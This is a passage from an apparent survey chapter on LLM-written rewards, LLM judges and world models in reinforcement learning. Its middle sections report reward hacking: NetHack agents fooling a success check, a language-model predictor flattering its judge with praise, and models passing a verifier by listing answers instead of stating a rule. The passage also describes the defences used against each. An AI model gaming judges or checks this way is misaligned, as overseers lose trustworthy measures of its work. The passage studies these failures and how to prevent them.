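Simple selection did about as well as diagnosis. Training on the best of three independent functions, chosen by probe runs, gave 92.3% on DoorKey 8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. In a second alternative, Haiku wrote two candidates and revised the better one twice, seeing only measurements. This averaged 98.4% and 61.7%, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for diagnosis with the fuller prompt, using the same number of language-model calls and training episodes. Neither difference is conclusive. Both alternatives use probe runs and a success rate, as diagnosis does, so the evidence for those two components is stronger than the evidence for the warnings.

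### False alarms

A warning can damage a good reward function by prompting the language model to rewrite it. The clearest case came from HalfCheetah and Hopper, which had no success test, so the script recorded a success rate of zero in every run, even when the average reward was around 2,000. High reward with zero success matched the rule for reward hacking, so the script issued the warning every round and Haiku kept removing parts of the reward that worked. Hopper agents ended with a return of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained for the same number of episodes on the simulator's default reward.

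Wang and colleagues replaced the rule for these two tasks with one that compared the average return in the first and second halves of the probe run. The false alarms stopped, but Hopper agents did no better, reaching 472 after a shorter final run. Longer training seems to have mattered more for Hopper than any change to the reward.

They also suspect false alarms on MiniGrid, where removing the reward-hacking warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. This is plausible because an agent that has learned to fetch the key and open the door, but not yet to finish, would have a high reward and a low success rate, as a reward-hacking agent would. But each figure comes from only three seeds. In the same tests, removing a different warning lowered KeyCorridor success from 71% to 18%, even though that warning needed more than 1,000 probe episodes to trigger and could never have appeared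 in a 500-episode run. Since average success can shift by 53 points after a change that has no effect, the 29-point rise is weak evidence of false alarms.

The KeyCorridor result of 86.7% is similarly unstable, since a repeat with five seeds gave 55.2%. Without the written descriptions of events in the interface, the figure went back up to 86.8%, possibly because the reward code was simpler or only by chance. The DoorKey 8×8 result is more stable, with repeats at 93% and 96.6%.

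Probe runs can mislead if they are too short, because a slow learner looks the same as a bad reward at first. The length of the probe determines how often the script misclassifies one as the other. With 300 episodes per probe, one of three DoorKey 8×8 runs ended at 0%, whereas all three succeeded with 500. KeyCorridor agents averaged 49% with 300-episode probes, 40% with 500 and 100% with 800.

### Judges that approve the wrong thing

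People can trace a fault in reward code to a specific line. When a language model judges behaviour directly, the faults are in its answers, and they may appear only after an agent has learned the behaviour that triggers them.

In NetHack's Oracle task, Motif's agents exploited the success check, which looked for the Oracle's symbol next to the agent's own on the screen. Klissarov and colleagues describe agents that waited for a type of monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed and ate it. A hallucinating character sees monsters in changing shapes. The agents then stayed close to another monster, without attacking it, until it looked like the Oracle and the check recorded a success.

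Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition because the behaviour appeared only when they combined Motif's reward with the task's reward. Presumably the agents learned from the judge's reward to survive long enough to find the trick, and the task's reward then reinforced it. A separate task metric did not reveal the error because the agents had exploited that metric, so someone had to look at what they were doing.

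Other judges are wrong about the behaviour itself. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied rewards from vision-language models, which compare images of the agent's behaviour with a written instruction. Agents with these rewards often did worse than agents given only an exploration bonus. They attributed this mainly to false positives (rewards for behaviour that did not follow the instruction), which they found more harmful than missed successes. Cosine similarity, which ELLM also used to compare texts, was especially prone to false positives.

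Early in training, even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false rewards. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2 of 100 episodes, and the judge approves 90% of successes and 5% of failures. The agent receives about 1.8 correct rewards and 4.9 false ones, so 73% of its rewards are false. If the mistakes are random, the agent can still learn, because a success earns 0.90 on average and a failure 0.05. But if the judge consistently approves one particular failure, such as stopping next to the goal, the agent can collect a reward every time by repeating it. A judge that misses half the successes and approves no failures slows learning but doesn't reward the wrong behavior.

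### Discounting uncertain rewards

Judges that disagree with each other, or with themselves, give some warning that a reward may be wrong. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, turns disagreement into caution by dividing an action's estimated value by a measure of doubt:

score(s, a) = μ(s, a) ÷ [1 + λ(ασₘ(s, a) + βσₕ(s, a))]

The agent keeps five estimates of each action's value, with average μ and standard deviation σₘ. The standard deviation of several annotators' rewards for the action is σₕ. Singha set λ to 2 and both α and β to 0.5. With these settings, an action with a μ of 10 and both standard deviations equal to 1 scores 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3, so the agent prefers an action with a value of 4 and no uncertainty.

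Singha tested this on a 10×10 grid with a goal worth 10 and three traps. The training reward added 4 for each visit to a trap, while the intended reward did not. Over the last 100 episodes, agents using DQN, a standard Q-learning method, visited the traps about 4,290 times, while the cautious agents visited them 274 times, or 93.6% fewer.

This is weak support for the method. The annotators were simulated, and none of the rewards came from a language model. The noisiest annotator had five times as much noise at the traps as elsewhere, which in effect marked the traps for the agent. The cautious agents averaged a reward of only 1.23 per episode, although reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, so they seem to have avoided the traps without often completing the task. Another table in the paper lists 10 trap visits for the same grid, not 274.

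Measuring disagreement could still be useful for language-model judges, for example by asking the same question several times in different words. This would help with vague or borderline behaviour, where the answers vary, but not with a mistake that every judge shares. Reward code returns the same number each time, so a flooded reward would show no disagreement unless several independently written functions were compared.

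### Self-praise and rule-based checks

When the agent is a language model, it can also learn to influence its judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a case where the policy was a language model being trained to predict what a terminal, website or other environment would return after an action. A language-model judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency, and the reward was the average score multiplied by five.

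The predictor learned to add praise to its predictions, such as a claim that the operation had succeeded "with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

The Qwen Team used three protections. A script passed only the text marked as the final prediction to the judge, so praise in the predictor's earlier reasoning had no effect. The judge's instructions separated content with one correct value from content that could reasonably vary, and required an exact match for the former. Some training examples also came with a program that checked the prediction and returned either zero or the full score. The judge's score counted nine times as much toward the reward as the program's. Praise cannot change the program's result, but the program's small weight means it can offset only a modest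 amount of flattery's effect on the judge.

A judge that is too strict can hold back training. The Qwen Team also tried asking a judge whether each prediction could have come from a real environment. Training barely made progress because the judge rejected too many good predictions, including some that were nearly identical to the real output.

Rule-based checks have loopholes too. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave language models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explained the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual check runs the answer on the same trains and accepts it if every label is right. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name, which passes the check without stating a rule. Others disguised the list as a rule.

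Helff and colleagues closed this loophole by renaming all the trains and cars and running the answer again. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They then trained two copies of the same model, one against each check. With the ordinary check, the gap between the scores on the original and renamed trains grew steadily from the middle of training. With the renaming check, it stayed near zero. Among existing models, only those trained with automatic checks as rewards took the shortcut. GPT-5-mini took it 0, 32 and 84 times at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The results come from a single kind of puzzle, but they suggest that a check needs to test for the intended solution and not only for the output it would produce. The Oracle check in NetHack had the same weakness.

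Reward hacking may have consequences beyond the task. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) reported that a language model that learned to hack its rewards could go on to misbehave in other ways. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), suggests that a model which practises such shortcuts learns to treat its evaluator as separate from the task, and carries that habit into new situations. The rewards in the 2025 study were not written by a language model, so the finding does not show how often generated rewards are faulty. It also concerns large language models, whereas a small network that learns to circle a grid has no other behaviour for the habit to affect.

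### Human review

People can notice a problem without having defined it beforehand, so they can catch faults that no metric covers, such as the robot in Text2Reward that lay down upside down. Wang and colleagues found the two main faults in their reward functions by reading the code. Reward programs are short, so reading one takes far less effort than most other checks.

Reading a reward program is easier than judging whether it is right, however. A reviewer who sees a bonus of 0.02 beside a goal reward of 1 can't tell that the bonus is too large without knowing γ and the time limit. Several researchers had presumably read the progress reward model's sample program before publication, yet the program still penalised the robot for succeeding. A reviewer can make such faults easier to see by calculating the return for completing the task slowly and for a few behaviours that don't complete it,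 such as standing still, walking in circles and repeating one rewarded action. If any of these earns more than completing the task slowly, the reward needs changing before an agent trains on it.

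## Language models that predict the next state

The environment reveals the true next state after every action, so researchers can measure how well a language model predicts it. The most direct approach is a language-model simulator, in which the prompt describes the current state and the agent's action in words and the model writes the next state. In DoorKey, the prompt might say that the agent is carrying a yellow key and facing a locked yellow door, then give the action "toggle". A correct output would say that the door is now open.

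This needs no new kind of network, since a language model already gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Multiplying these probabilities over the tokens x₁ to xₖ of a description of s′ gives an approximate transition function:

T(s, a, s′) ≈ P(x₁ | s, a) · P(x₂ | s, a, x₁) · … · P(xₖ | s, a, x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

The approximation is loose because "the door is open" and "the door stands open" describe the same state but get separate probabilities.

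*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the same training can produce both a policy and a world model. States and actions alternate in a written record of an episode. A language model learns a policy by learning to predict the actions from the preceding text, and a transition function by learning to predict the states.

### The whole state or only the change

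A language model can write out the complete next state or only what differs from the current one. A complete description of a DoorKey grid repeats every wall and object, even though toggling the door changes only one value. Repeating them takes time, and each one could be copied incorrectly. With the shorter form, the language model writes something like "door: open" and a program updates the stored state. The program leaves everything else as it was, so any effect the language model omits is missing from the predicted state.

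A simulator also has to recognise actions that fail. A language model trained on many stories in which people open doors might predict that DoorKey's door opens even when the agent has no key. *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits the prediction between two language models, each fine-tuned (trained further on examples). One lists an action's preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and the other lists its effects. GPT-4 then compares the preconditions with a written description of the state. If they all hold, it adds the effects to the description and deletes anything that contradicts them.

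Xie and colleagues chose cooking because most steps in a recipe depend on earlier ones. They had no training examples, so they used GPT-4 to write more than 2,000 plans of about 20 steps each, with preconditions and effects for every step. GPT-4 could list these when asked, but didn't always apply them when it wrote a plan. In studies with human participants, the fine-tuned models' answers agreed with people's understanding of the actions. Separating preconditions from effects makes mistakes easier to trace, since a user can see whether the system misjudged what frying an egg requires or what frying changes. However, GPT-4 can also make mistakes when it compares the lists of preconditions and effects with the state.

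### Searching through predicted states

An agent that can predict next states can try out actions in its model before taking one in the environment. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses a single language model both to propose actions and to predict their results. Its system, RAP (Reasoning via Planning), combines these proposals and predictions with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and mostly explores the promising branches.

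One of their tests was Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the agent rearranges up to five blocks into given stacks. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Starting from the current state, the program moves down the existing tree, choosing one action at each state, until it reaches a state that it has not yet explored.
2. The language model predicts the state that each possible next move would lead to, and the program adds these states to the tree. It offers only moves that the puzzle's rules allow.
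3. The search continues from one of the new states, taking the best-looking move each time, until it reaches the goal or a depth limit.
4. The program uses the rewards along this path to update its Q-values, written Q(s, a).

In the first step, the program chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w · √(ln N(s) ÷ N(s, a))

N(s) is the number of visits to state s, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried action a there, and w is the weight on exploration. Suppose w is 1 and, after nine visits, one action has a Q of 0.6 from eight tries and another has a Q of 0.5 from one try. Their scores are 1.12 and 1.98, so the search tries the second action next despite its lower Q.

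The reward for a move depends on the probability the language model assigns to it and on how many of the goal's conditions the predicted state meets. The table shows the share of problems solved, grouped by the smallest number of moves needed.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, any of ten plans correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
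| GPT-4, one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| RAP with LLaMA-33B, 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |

RAP solved 64% of the 201 problems with a much weaker language model than GPT-4, which solved about 48%. Nearly all of that lead came from the shorter problems, since RAP led by only two percentage points on the six-move problems, or about two problems. In one example, the language model's first plan met one goal in a way that blocked the other. RAP started with the same mistake, but later rounds of the search found a plan that worked.

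The comparison doesn't show how much the predicted states contributed, because RAP also had a list of legal moves and a score for getting closer to the goal, which the single-plan methods lacked. When Hao and colleagues ran RAP with the larger Llama 2 70B on a fuller set of about 600 problems, it solved 51%, compared with 5% for single plans. But long plans remained difficult, with RAP's success rate falling from 76% on four-move problems to 9% on 12-move ones.

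RAP was also tested on school mathematics problems, where the state is the values worked out so far and the action is the next sub-question. It answered 51.6% of the problems correctly when it combined the answers from ten rounds, compared with 46.8% for a vote among ten ordinary solutions. These problems have no environment, so "predicting the next state" only means answering the sub-question. The figures date from 2023, and today's language models are far stronger than the ones tested.

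### Guessing what the agent cannot see

An agent in a house may not know where things are, so it has to estimate the current state as well as predict what its actions will do. *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning* (Lee, Hsu and Zhao, 2023) presents LLM-MCTS, which uses tree search to plan how to move objects around a simulated home. The system already has a transition function that computes what each action does. The language model fills in what is unknown about the starting state, such as where the fruit is likely to be.

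Before the search, the system asks the language model several times where each object might be and treats the answers as a probability distribution. If eight out of ten answers put an apple in the fridge, about 80% of the simulated futures begin with it there. The system also asks several times what the agent should do next. The share of answers that name action a gives π̂(a | h), where h is the history of actions and observations so far. In each simulated future, the program draws a set of object positions and repeatedly chooses the action with the highest value of

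Q(h, a) + c · π̂(a | h) · √N(h) ÷ (N(h, a) + 1)

The search works out what the agent would then observe, follows the simulated future to its reward, and updates Q along the way. N again counts visits and tries, and c is a weight. The last term shrinks as N(h, a) grows, so the language model's suggestions have the most influence on actions the search has rarely tried.

This combination did better than search without the suggested actions, and better than GPT-3.5 choosing actions by itself. To explain when a world model should beat a policy, Lee and colleagues compare how much information each needs. For flights between 100 cities, a policy needs the right next flight for each of the 9,900 pairs of start and destination. A world model needs only the list of direct flights, and a search algorithm can work out the routes. They cite a result from learning theory that methods with shorter descriptions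 tend to generalise better. In their test on flight routes, the language model did better as a world model than as a policy. The argument depends on having a search algorithm that can handle the problem. By the same argument, a policy should do better when the right action is simple but its consequences are complicated.

### Learning from text and experience together

RAP and LLM-MCTS use pretrained language models. *Learning to Model the World with Language* (Lin et al., 2023) introduced Dynalang, which instead trains a world model on what the agent sees and reads. At each step, the world model receives an image and a piece of text and learns to predict future images, text and rewards. A sentence such as "the plates are in the kitchen" helps it predict what the agent will see there, so it learns to connect the words with the sight. The agent then practises in the world model, as in DLLM.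 Dynalang can also train on text alone, without actions or rewards.

*Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes world models that take a short manual as input and must make predictions consistent with it. The manual describes how each character in a grid game behaves. If the model predicts a character's behaviour wrongly, a person can correct it by changing that character's description, without collecting new experience. The main difficulty is generalising to manuals that combine familiar descriptions in new ways.

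### GPT-4 as a game engine

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a general-purpose language model predicts the next state correctly, which none of the systems above shows. The test used 31 small text games about everyday tasks and elementary science, such as mixing paint or heating a bath. GPT-4 received an action, the state as structured text and usually the game's rules, then predicted the next state, the score and whether the game had ended. For each action verb, the test included up to ten transitions that changed the state and up to ten that did not, for a total of 2,954.

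| Rules in the prompt | State changes: full state | State changes: difference only | No change: full state | No change: difference only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 59.9% | 51.6% | 63.5% | 73.9% |
| Written by a language model | 59.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% | 72.2% |
| None | 54.1% | 52.2% | 56.6% | 70.4% |

GPT-4 never predicted more than 59.9% of transitions correctly when the state was supposed to change. Having it write only the difference between states raised accuracy by about ten percentage points when nothing should have changed, but usually lowered accuracy when something should have.

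GPT-4 predicted the direct effects of an action more accurately than the changes the environment made afterwards. For example, when an agent turns on a tap, the direct effect is that the tap is on, and the environment then fills the cup in the sink. In separate tests, GPT-4 correctly predicted up to 77.1% of the direct changes but at most 49.7% of the environment's changes. When it had to predict both together, it often left out the environment's changes, including some it could predict in a separate test. It handled most simple yes-or-no properties well. Its errors were concentrated in properties that required arithmetic (such as temperature), common sense (such as a camera's focus) or scientific knowledge.

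Wang and colleagues also tested four of the paper's authors on a sample from the five games where GPT-4 had done worst on direct effects. The four averaged 80%, while GPT-4 averaged 49%. This shows that the transitions were predictable from the rules, although the choice of games favoured the humans.

Giving the model the rules helped most where general knowledge was least useful. When the model predicted the full state, its accuracy on changes made by the environment rose from 24.4% without rules to 44.1% with rules that a language model had written from the game's source code. Its accuracy in predicting the score and whether the game had ended rose from 61.5% to 92.1%. A game's scoring system is arbitrary, so general knowledge could not replace the rules.

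Real software rarely comes with such a neat set of rules, but it often has documentation. R-WoM (2025), a system for agents that operate computers, looks up relevant tutorials and adds them to the prompt before the language model predicts what an action will do. The tutorials can supply details that were missing from the training data or have changed since, as long as they match the installed version.

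### Fine-tuning on recorded transitions

Training on an environment's own transitions has raised accuracy much more than prompting has. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two in five text environments: ALFWorld (a simulated household), SciWorld (school science experiments), TextWorld (text adventures), WebShop (an online shop) and StableToolBench (calls to a wide range of software tools). They had GPT-4o play the first four, collecting 40,000 trajectories from each of the first three and 70,000 from WebShop. They then fine-tuned two small open language models to predict the environment's next response from the history and the latest action.

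| Environment | GPT-4o, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.5% | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 45.8% | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 7.9% | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 58.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.9% |

A prediction counted as correct only if the text and the success signal matched the real ones exactly. True descriptions in different words counted as wrong, so the TextWorld figures are lower bounds. Part of the gain from fine-tuning therefore probably comes from learning how an environment phrases its responses. GPT-5's results support this, since three examples raised its accuracy on TextWorld from 9.2% to 44.3%, too large a jump to come only from learning new facts about the game.

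The increase from GPT-4's 59.9% to 99% therefore mainly reflects a change of method on different games. Newer general-purpose models weren't always better in these tests. Without examples, GPT-5 was less accurate than GPT-4o in ALFWorld, SciWorld and WebShop. These results fit Murphy's doubts about prompting alone.

The near-perfect scores also depended on information that an agent would not have. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulator started with a full description of the environment, including things hidden from the agent, such as the contents of closed drawers. It still had to learn the rules, and it worked well in ALFWorld even with new rooms and layouts. About 20,000 trajectories were enough for the three rule-based environments. Accuracy kept improving up to about 70,000 in WebShop and was still rising at 160,000 in StableToolBench, presumably because tool responses contain facts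 that can't be predicted from rules.

### How small errors add up

A search or a simulated episode feeds each predicted state into the next prediction, so one mistake can make all the later predictions wrong. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then n steps are all correct with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
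| 60% | 8% | 0.6% | about 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

At GPT-4's accuracy in the text games, fewer than 10% of five-step rollouts would be free of error. At 99% accuracy, about 39% of 50-step rollouts would still contain at least one mistake. A simulator would need to predict about 99.8% of steps correctly to keep 90% of 50-step rollouts free of error.

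Real errors are not independent and often cluster in situations that the simulator handles badly. Suppose that it is always right in half the houses and right 98% of the time in the others. Its average accuracy is still 99%, but about 68% of 50-step rollouts are free of error, compared with 61% if it were 99% accurate in every house. The mistakes are concentrated in fewer episodes, but in the difficult houses only about 36% of rollouts are free of error.

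Planning doesn't always require a perfect rollout, because many mistakes have no effect on the plan. Li and colleagues tested this by having seven agents act inside the fine-tuned simulator, then replaying their actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' success rate when they acted in the real environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means the two success rates were equal. With the fine-tuned Qwen model, the average ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. At 98.6% accuracy per step, only about half of 50-step SciWorld rollouts would be free of error, so the replayed plans did better than this calculation suggests, presumably because some episodes were shorter and some errors were harmless.

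The averages hide some serious failures. GPT-4o-mini completed every simulated TextWorld game and 97% of the real games when it played them directly, but the actions it took in the simulated games worked in only 69% of the real ones. The simulator had been trained on GPT-4o's behaviour, and weaker agents tend to take actions that GPT-4o would not. Training on trajectories from four different agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio in SciWorld from 0.49 to 0.81. But it solved only 13% of the real SciWorld tasks, so the ratio is based on few successes.

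Most of the problems in WebShop came from search results, which the simulator had to invent. When a rollout began with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Regular contact with the real environment limits how much errors build up, and the size of those errors affects how far ahead an agent can safely plan.

An agent can also use a simulator for a single important step. In WebShop, checking out ends the episode and can't be undone. Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout first and continue shopping if the simulator predicted failure. With up to two checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 32% and GPT-5's from 51% to 53%. GPT-4-turbo improved from 18% to 33%, but reached only 26% when it could check up to 50 times. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks lead the agent into unfamiliar behaviour, which makes the simulator less reliable.

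### Simulating computers and websites

*Qwen-AgentWorld*, published in June 2026, extends next-state prediction to the software that language-model agents use. It covers terminals, search engines, programming projects, other software tools, Android phones, websites and desktop computers, with screens represented as structured text. The Qwen Team drew on more than 10 million recorded interactions and trained two models, the larger with 397 billion parameters, in three stages:

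1. In continued pre-training, the model learns to predict the environment's responses token by token. It also reads texts on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, since simulating a hospital's software requires some medical knowledge. Many tools simply repeat their input, so the training largely ignores such responses.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reason about the next state before writing it. A general-purpose language model produced three attempts at each example, and a judge chose the best. After discarding poor ones, the researchers kept 7,094 examples.
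3. In reinforcement learning, the model earns the mixed reward described earlier, from a language-model judge and some checking programs. The researchers used only one turn from each recorded interaction, because training soon collapsed when many examples shared the same long history.

They tested the resulting model on their own benchmark, AgentWorldBench, which contains 2,170 real responses from environments in which strong agents were working. GPT-5.2 compared each predicted response with the real one and scored it from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The benchmark converts the average to a scale from 0 to 100.

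| Model | Search | Terminal | Programming | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B | 37.82 | 57.73 | 68.49 | 58.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.26 | 53.69 | 66.29 | 58.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.30 | 57.51 | 64.55 | 57.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.14 | 59.18 | 64.10 | 56.59 |
| Qwen3.5, 397B, before this training | 30.81 | 55.30 | 64.44 | 54.74 |

The average of 58.71 is a judge's rating, not the percentage of predictions that were right, so it can't be compared with the accuracies in text games. A response with perfect formatting and false contents can still earn a middling score, and factuality was the weakest of the five qualities. The scores also depend on the judge. Two other language models gave higher scores than GPT-5.2, though they ranked the simulators in nearly the same order.

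Search was the hardest area for every model tested, with a best score of 37.82. A simulator can use earlier commands to predict what a new command will do to a folder, but they don't tell it what a search engine will return today. More training on how search engines behave would not supply that information.

Qwen-AgentWorld leads GPT-5.4 by only 0.46 points, and its training may have given it an advantage. The reward in the third stage used the same five qualities as the benchmark, so the model was trained on the criteria used to test it. The gain of nearly four points over the untrained Qwen3.5 could come from both better prediction and a closer match to what a judge rewards. The Qwen Team reports that separate rule-based checks support the main results.

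The same question arises in an experiment on how well the training transfers. The researchers took a Qwen model without world-model training and trained it by reinforcement learning on terminal interactions alone. Within 100 training steps, its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose in three areas it had not practised, from 20.2 to 32.0 on search, from 52.0 to 63.5 on programming and from 53.5 to 58.5 on other tools. The researchers conclude that the model learned general knowledge of how environments respond. But the gains appeared within the first ten steps, which seems fast for learning about environments. They could also mean that the model quickly learned how to present its answers to the judge.

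Reinforcement World Model Learning (RWML), a method from 2026, trains language models to predict the next state without using a judge to score the predictions. The reward depends on how close the embedding of the predicted state is to that of the real next state. A correct prediction in different words can still score well, and adding praise or other text meant to sway a judge doesn't help. However, the reward may miss small differences in wording that have large consequences, since "the door is locked" and "the door is unlocked" are nearly the same sentence.

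## Transition models written as program code

A language model can write the transition function as a program instead of predicting each next state itself. The program then runs without the language model, which is needed again only if the program turns out to be wrong. Researchers call such a program a code world model.

The most obvious advantage of code is speed. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala et al., 2024) compared the time GPT-4 Turbo and generated programs took to predict one step in a few simulated control tasks. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, GPT-4 Turbo took 2.2 seconds and the program took 0.00005 seconds. For a humanoid robot, the times were 147 seconds and 0.0001 seconds. None of GPT-4 Turbo's predictions in this small sample was accurate. The speed difference matters most to a planner, which simulates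 many steps before it takes one. The study's tree search could simulate up to 2,500 steps per decision, which would take about an eighth of a second with the CartPole program and an hour and a half with GPT-4 Turbo.

An ordinary program gives the same output whenever it receives the same state and action, so a developer can reproduce a fault by repeating the input. A script can test the program on recorded transitions, since each one contains the state, the action and the next state.

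### Testing a DoorKey program

Here is the part of a DoorKey transition program that handles the door:

```python
OPEN, CLOSED, LOCKED = 0, 1, 2
TOGGLE = 5

def step(state, action):
    new = dict(state)
    if action == TOGGLE and state["facing"] == "door":
        if state["door"] == LOCKED:
            if state["carrying"] == "key":
                new["door"] = CLOSED      # the mistake
        elif state["door"] == CLOSED:
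            new["door"] = OPEN
        else:
            new["door"] = CLOSED
    return new
```

One recorded transition is enough for a test:

```python
before = {"facing": "door", "door": LOCKED, "carrying": "key"}
after  = {"facing": "door", "door": OPEN,   "carrying": "key"}
assert step(before, TOGGLE) == after
```

The test fails because the program predicts a closed door, but the real door is open. If the prompt includes both the predicted and actual states, a language model can find the faulty line and change CLOSED to OPEN. Without this correction, a planner would toggle the door twice, and the second toggle would close it again.

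The program also fails to check whether the key matches the door's colour. DoorKey has a single key that always fits, so the program would pass this test on any number of DoorKey recordings but fail in a room with two keys.

### Recipes and planning operators

Some earlier systems used the language model for only part of the transition function. DECKARD, from *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (Nottingham and colleagues, 2023), uses a language model to predict Minecraft's crafting graph, which shows what each item requires. For example, a wooden pickaxe requires planks and sticks, which both come from logs. The agent uses the graph to decide what to collect next and corrects it from experience.

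Some wrong guesses are easier to correct than others. If the graph leaves out an ingredient, crafting the item fails, which exposes the mistake. An unnecessary ingredient is harder to detect because the agent wastes time collecting it but the crafting still works, so the mistake can remain in the graph.

Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, had the language model write planning operators in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. An operator lists an action's preconditions and effects. Unlocking a door might look like this:

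```
(:action unlock
  :parameters (?k - key ?d - door)
  :precondition (and (holding ?k) (facing ?d) (locked ?d))
  :effect (and (not (locked ?d)) (open ?d)))
```

A standard planning program can then work out a sequence of actions without the language model. In Guan and colleagues' method, validators and people correct the operators before planning. A validator is a program that checks whether the PDDL is well formed, so it can detect a misspelt condition but not an operator that wrongly leaves the door closed, which is still valid PDDL. A person has to find that kind of error, or the agent discovers it by acting.

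Dainese and colleagues point out two limits of PDDL methods. Somebody has to supply the conditions, such as "holding" and "facing", and the plans consist of high-level actions, so a separate controller has to turn "unlock the door" into movements. A Python program can cover the whole transition function, down to single moves, but the language model can make many more mistakes in writing it.

### GIF-MCTS: a tree search over programs

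Dainese and colleagues start with a written description of an environment and a small set of recorded episodes. For most environments, they collected five episodes of random actions and five of mediocre play, with at most 100 steps in each. The language model has to write a Python class whose `step` function takes a state and an action and returns the next state, the reward and whether the episode has ended.

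Their method, GIF-MCTS, is a Monte Carlo tree search like the one in RAP, except that each node is a program instead of a state of the world. GIF stands for the three possible moves:

- **Generate.** The language model receives the opening lines of a program and writes the rest. Each further generate move keeps two more lines, so different branches try different continuations.
- **Improve.** The language model receives a complete program and one transition that it predicted wrongly, with the correct result. It explains the error before rewriting the program.
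- **Fix.** The language model receives a program that crashed, together with the error message, and repairs it.

After each move, a script runs the new program on all N recorded transitions and calculates its accuracy:

A = (1/N) Σ ⅓ · ([next state correct] + [reward correct] + [end signal correct])

Each bracket is 1 if the prediction matches the recording and 0 otherwise. The accuracy becomes the value of the new node, and the search uses it to update the nodes above. To choose a move, the search looks for the highest value of

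v + 0.1 · √(ln N_p ÷ (n + 1))

Here v is the actual or estimated value of the move, N_p is the number of visits to the parent node, and n is the number of times the search has already made the same type of move from that node. If the parent has nine visits, a sixth generate move with an estimated value of 0.80 scores 0.86 and a first improve move with an estimated value of 0.75 scores 0.90, so the search tries the improve move.

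A program that crashes has an accuracy of zero, so the search would normally abandon it even if its only fault were a missing bracket. GIF-MCTS therefore gives it a temporary value of 0.99, which makes a fix move very likely. The value falls with each failed repair and reaches zero after the third.

### Prediction accuracy and planning return

Dainese and colleagues tested the method on 18 standard environments. Six have discrete actions, such as "left" and "right", and twelve have continuous actions, mostly forces on the joints of simulated robots. For comparison, they built their own version of WorldCoder's code search, which always revises a complete program. Each method got 50 language-model calls when using Llama 3 70B and 10 when using GPT-4 Turbo.

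| Language model and method | Discrete: accuracy | Discrete: return | Continuous: accuracy | Continuous: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GIF-MCTS | 84% | 0.76 | 35% | 0.22 |
| Llama 3, WorldCoder's search | 79% | 0.60 | 32% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GIF-MCTS | 91% | 0.81 | 40% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, WorldCoder's search | 87% | 0.79 | 24% | 0.20 |

The return columns show how well a planner did in the real environment when it used the generated program to look ahead. A value of 0 matches random actions, and 1 matches the same planner with the real environment as its model.

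The accuracy figures come from the same transitions that guided the search, so they don't measure how well a program predicts new ones. They also overstate how good the programs are on the continuous tasks. Five of the twelve programs that GPT-4 Turbo wrote with GIF-MCTS scored 33% or 34%, about what a program would get if it always predicted that the episode continues and got every next state and reward wrong. These robots normally run in a physics simulator, which the generated code could not call, so the language model had to approximate the physics in a few dozen lines.

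Accuracy and return can come apart in both directions:

| Environment (GPT-4 Turbo, GIF-MCTS) | Accuracy | Return |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100% | 0.99 |
| Taxi | 99% | 0.87 |
| Blackjack | 93% | 0.41 |
| InvertedPendulum | 66% | 0.08 |
| Reacher | 42% | 0.88 |
| Ant | 33% | 0.69 |

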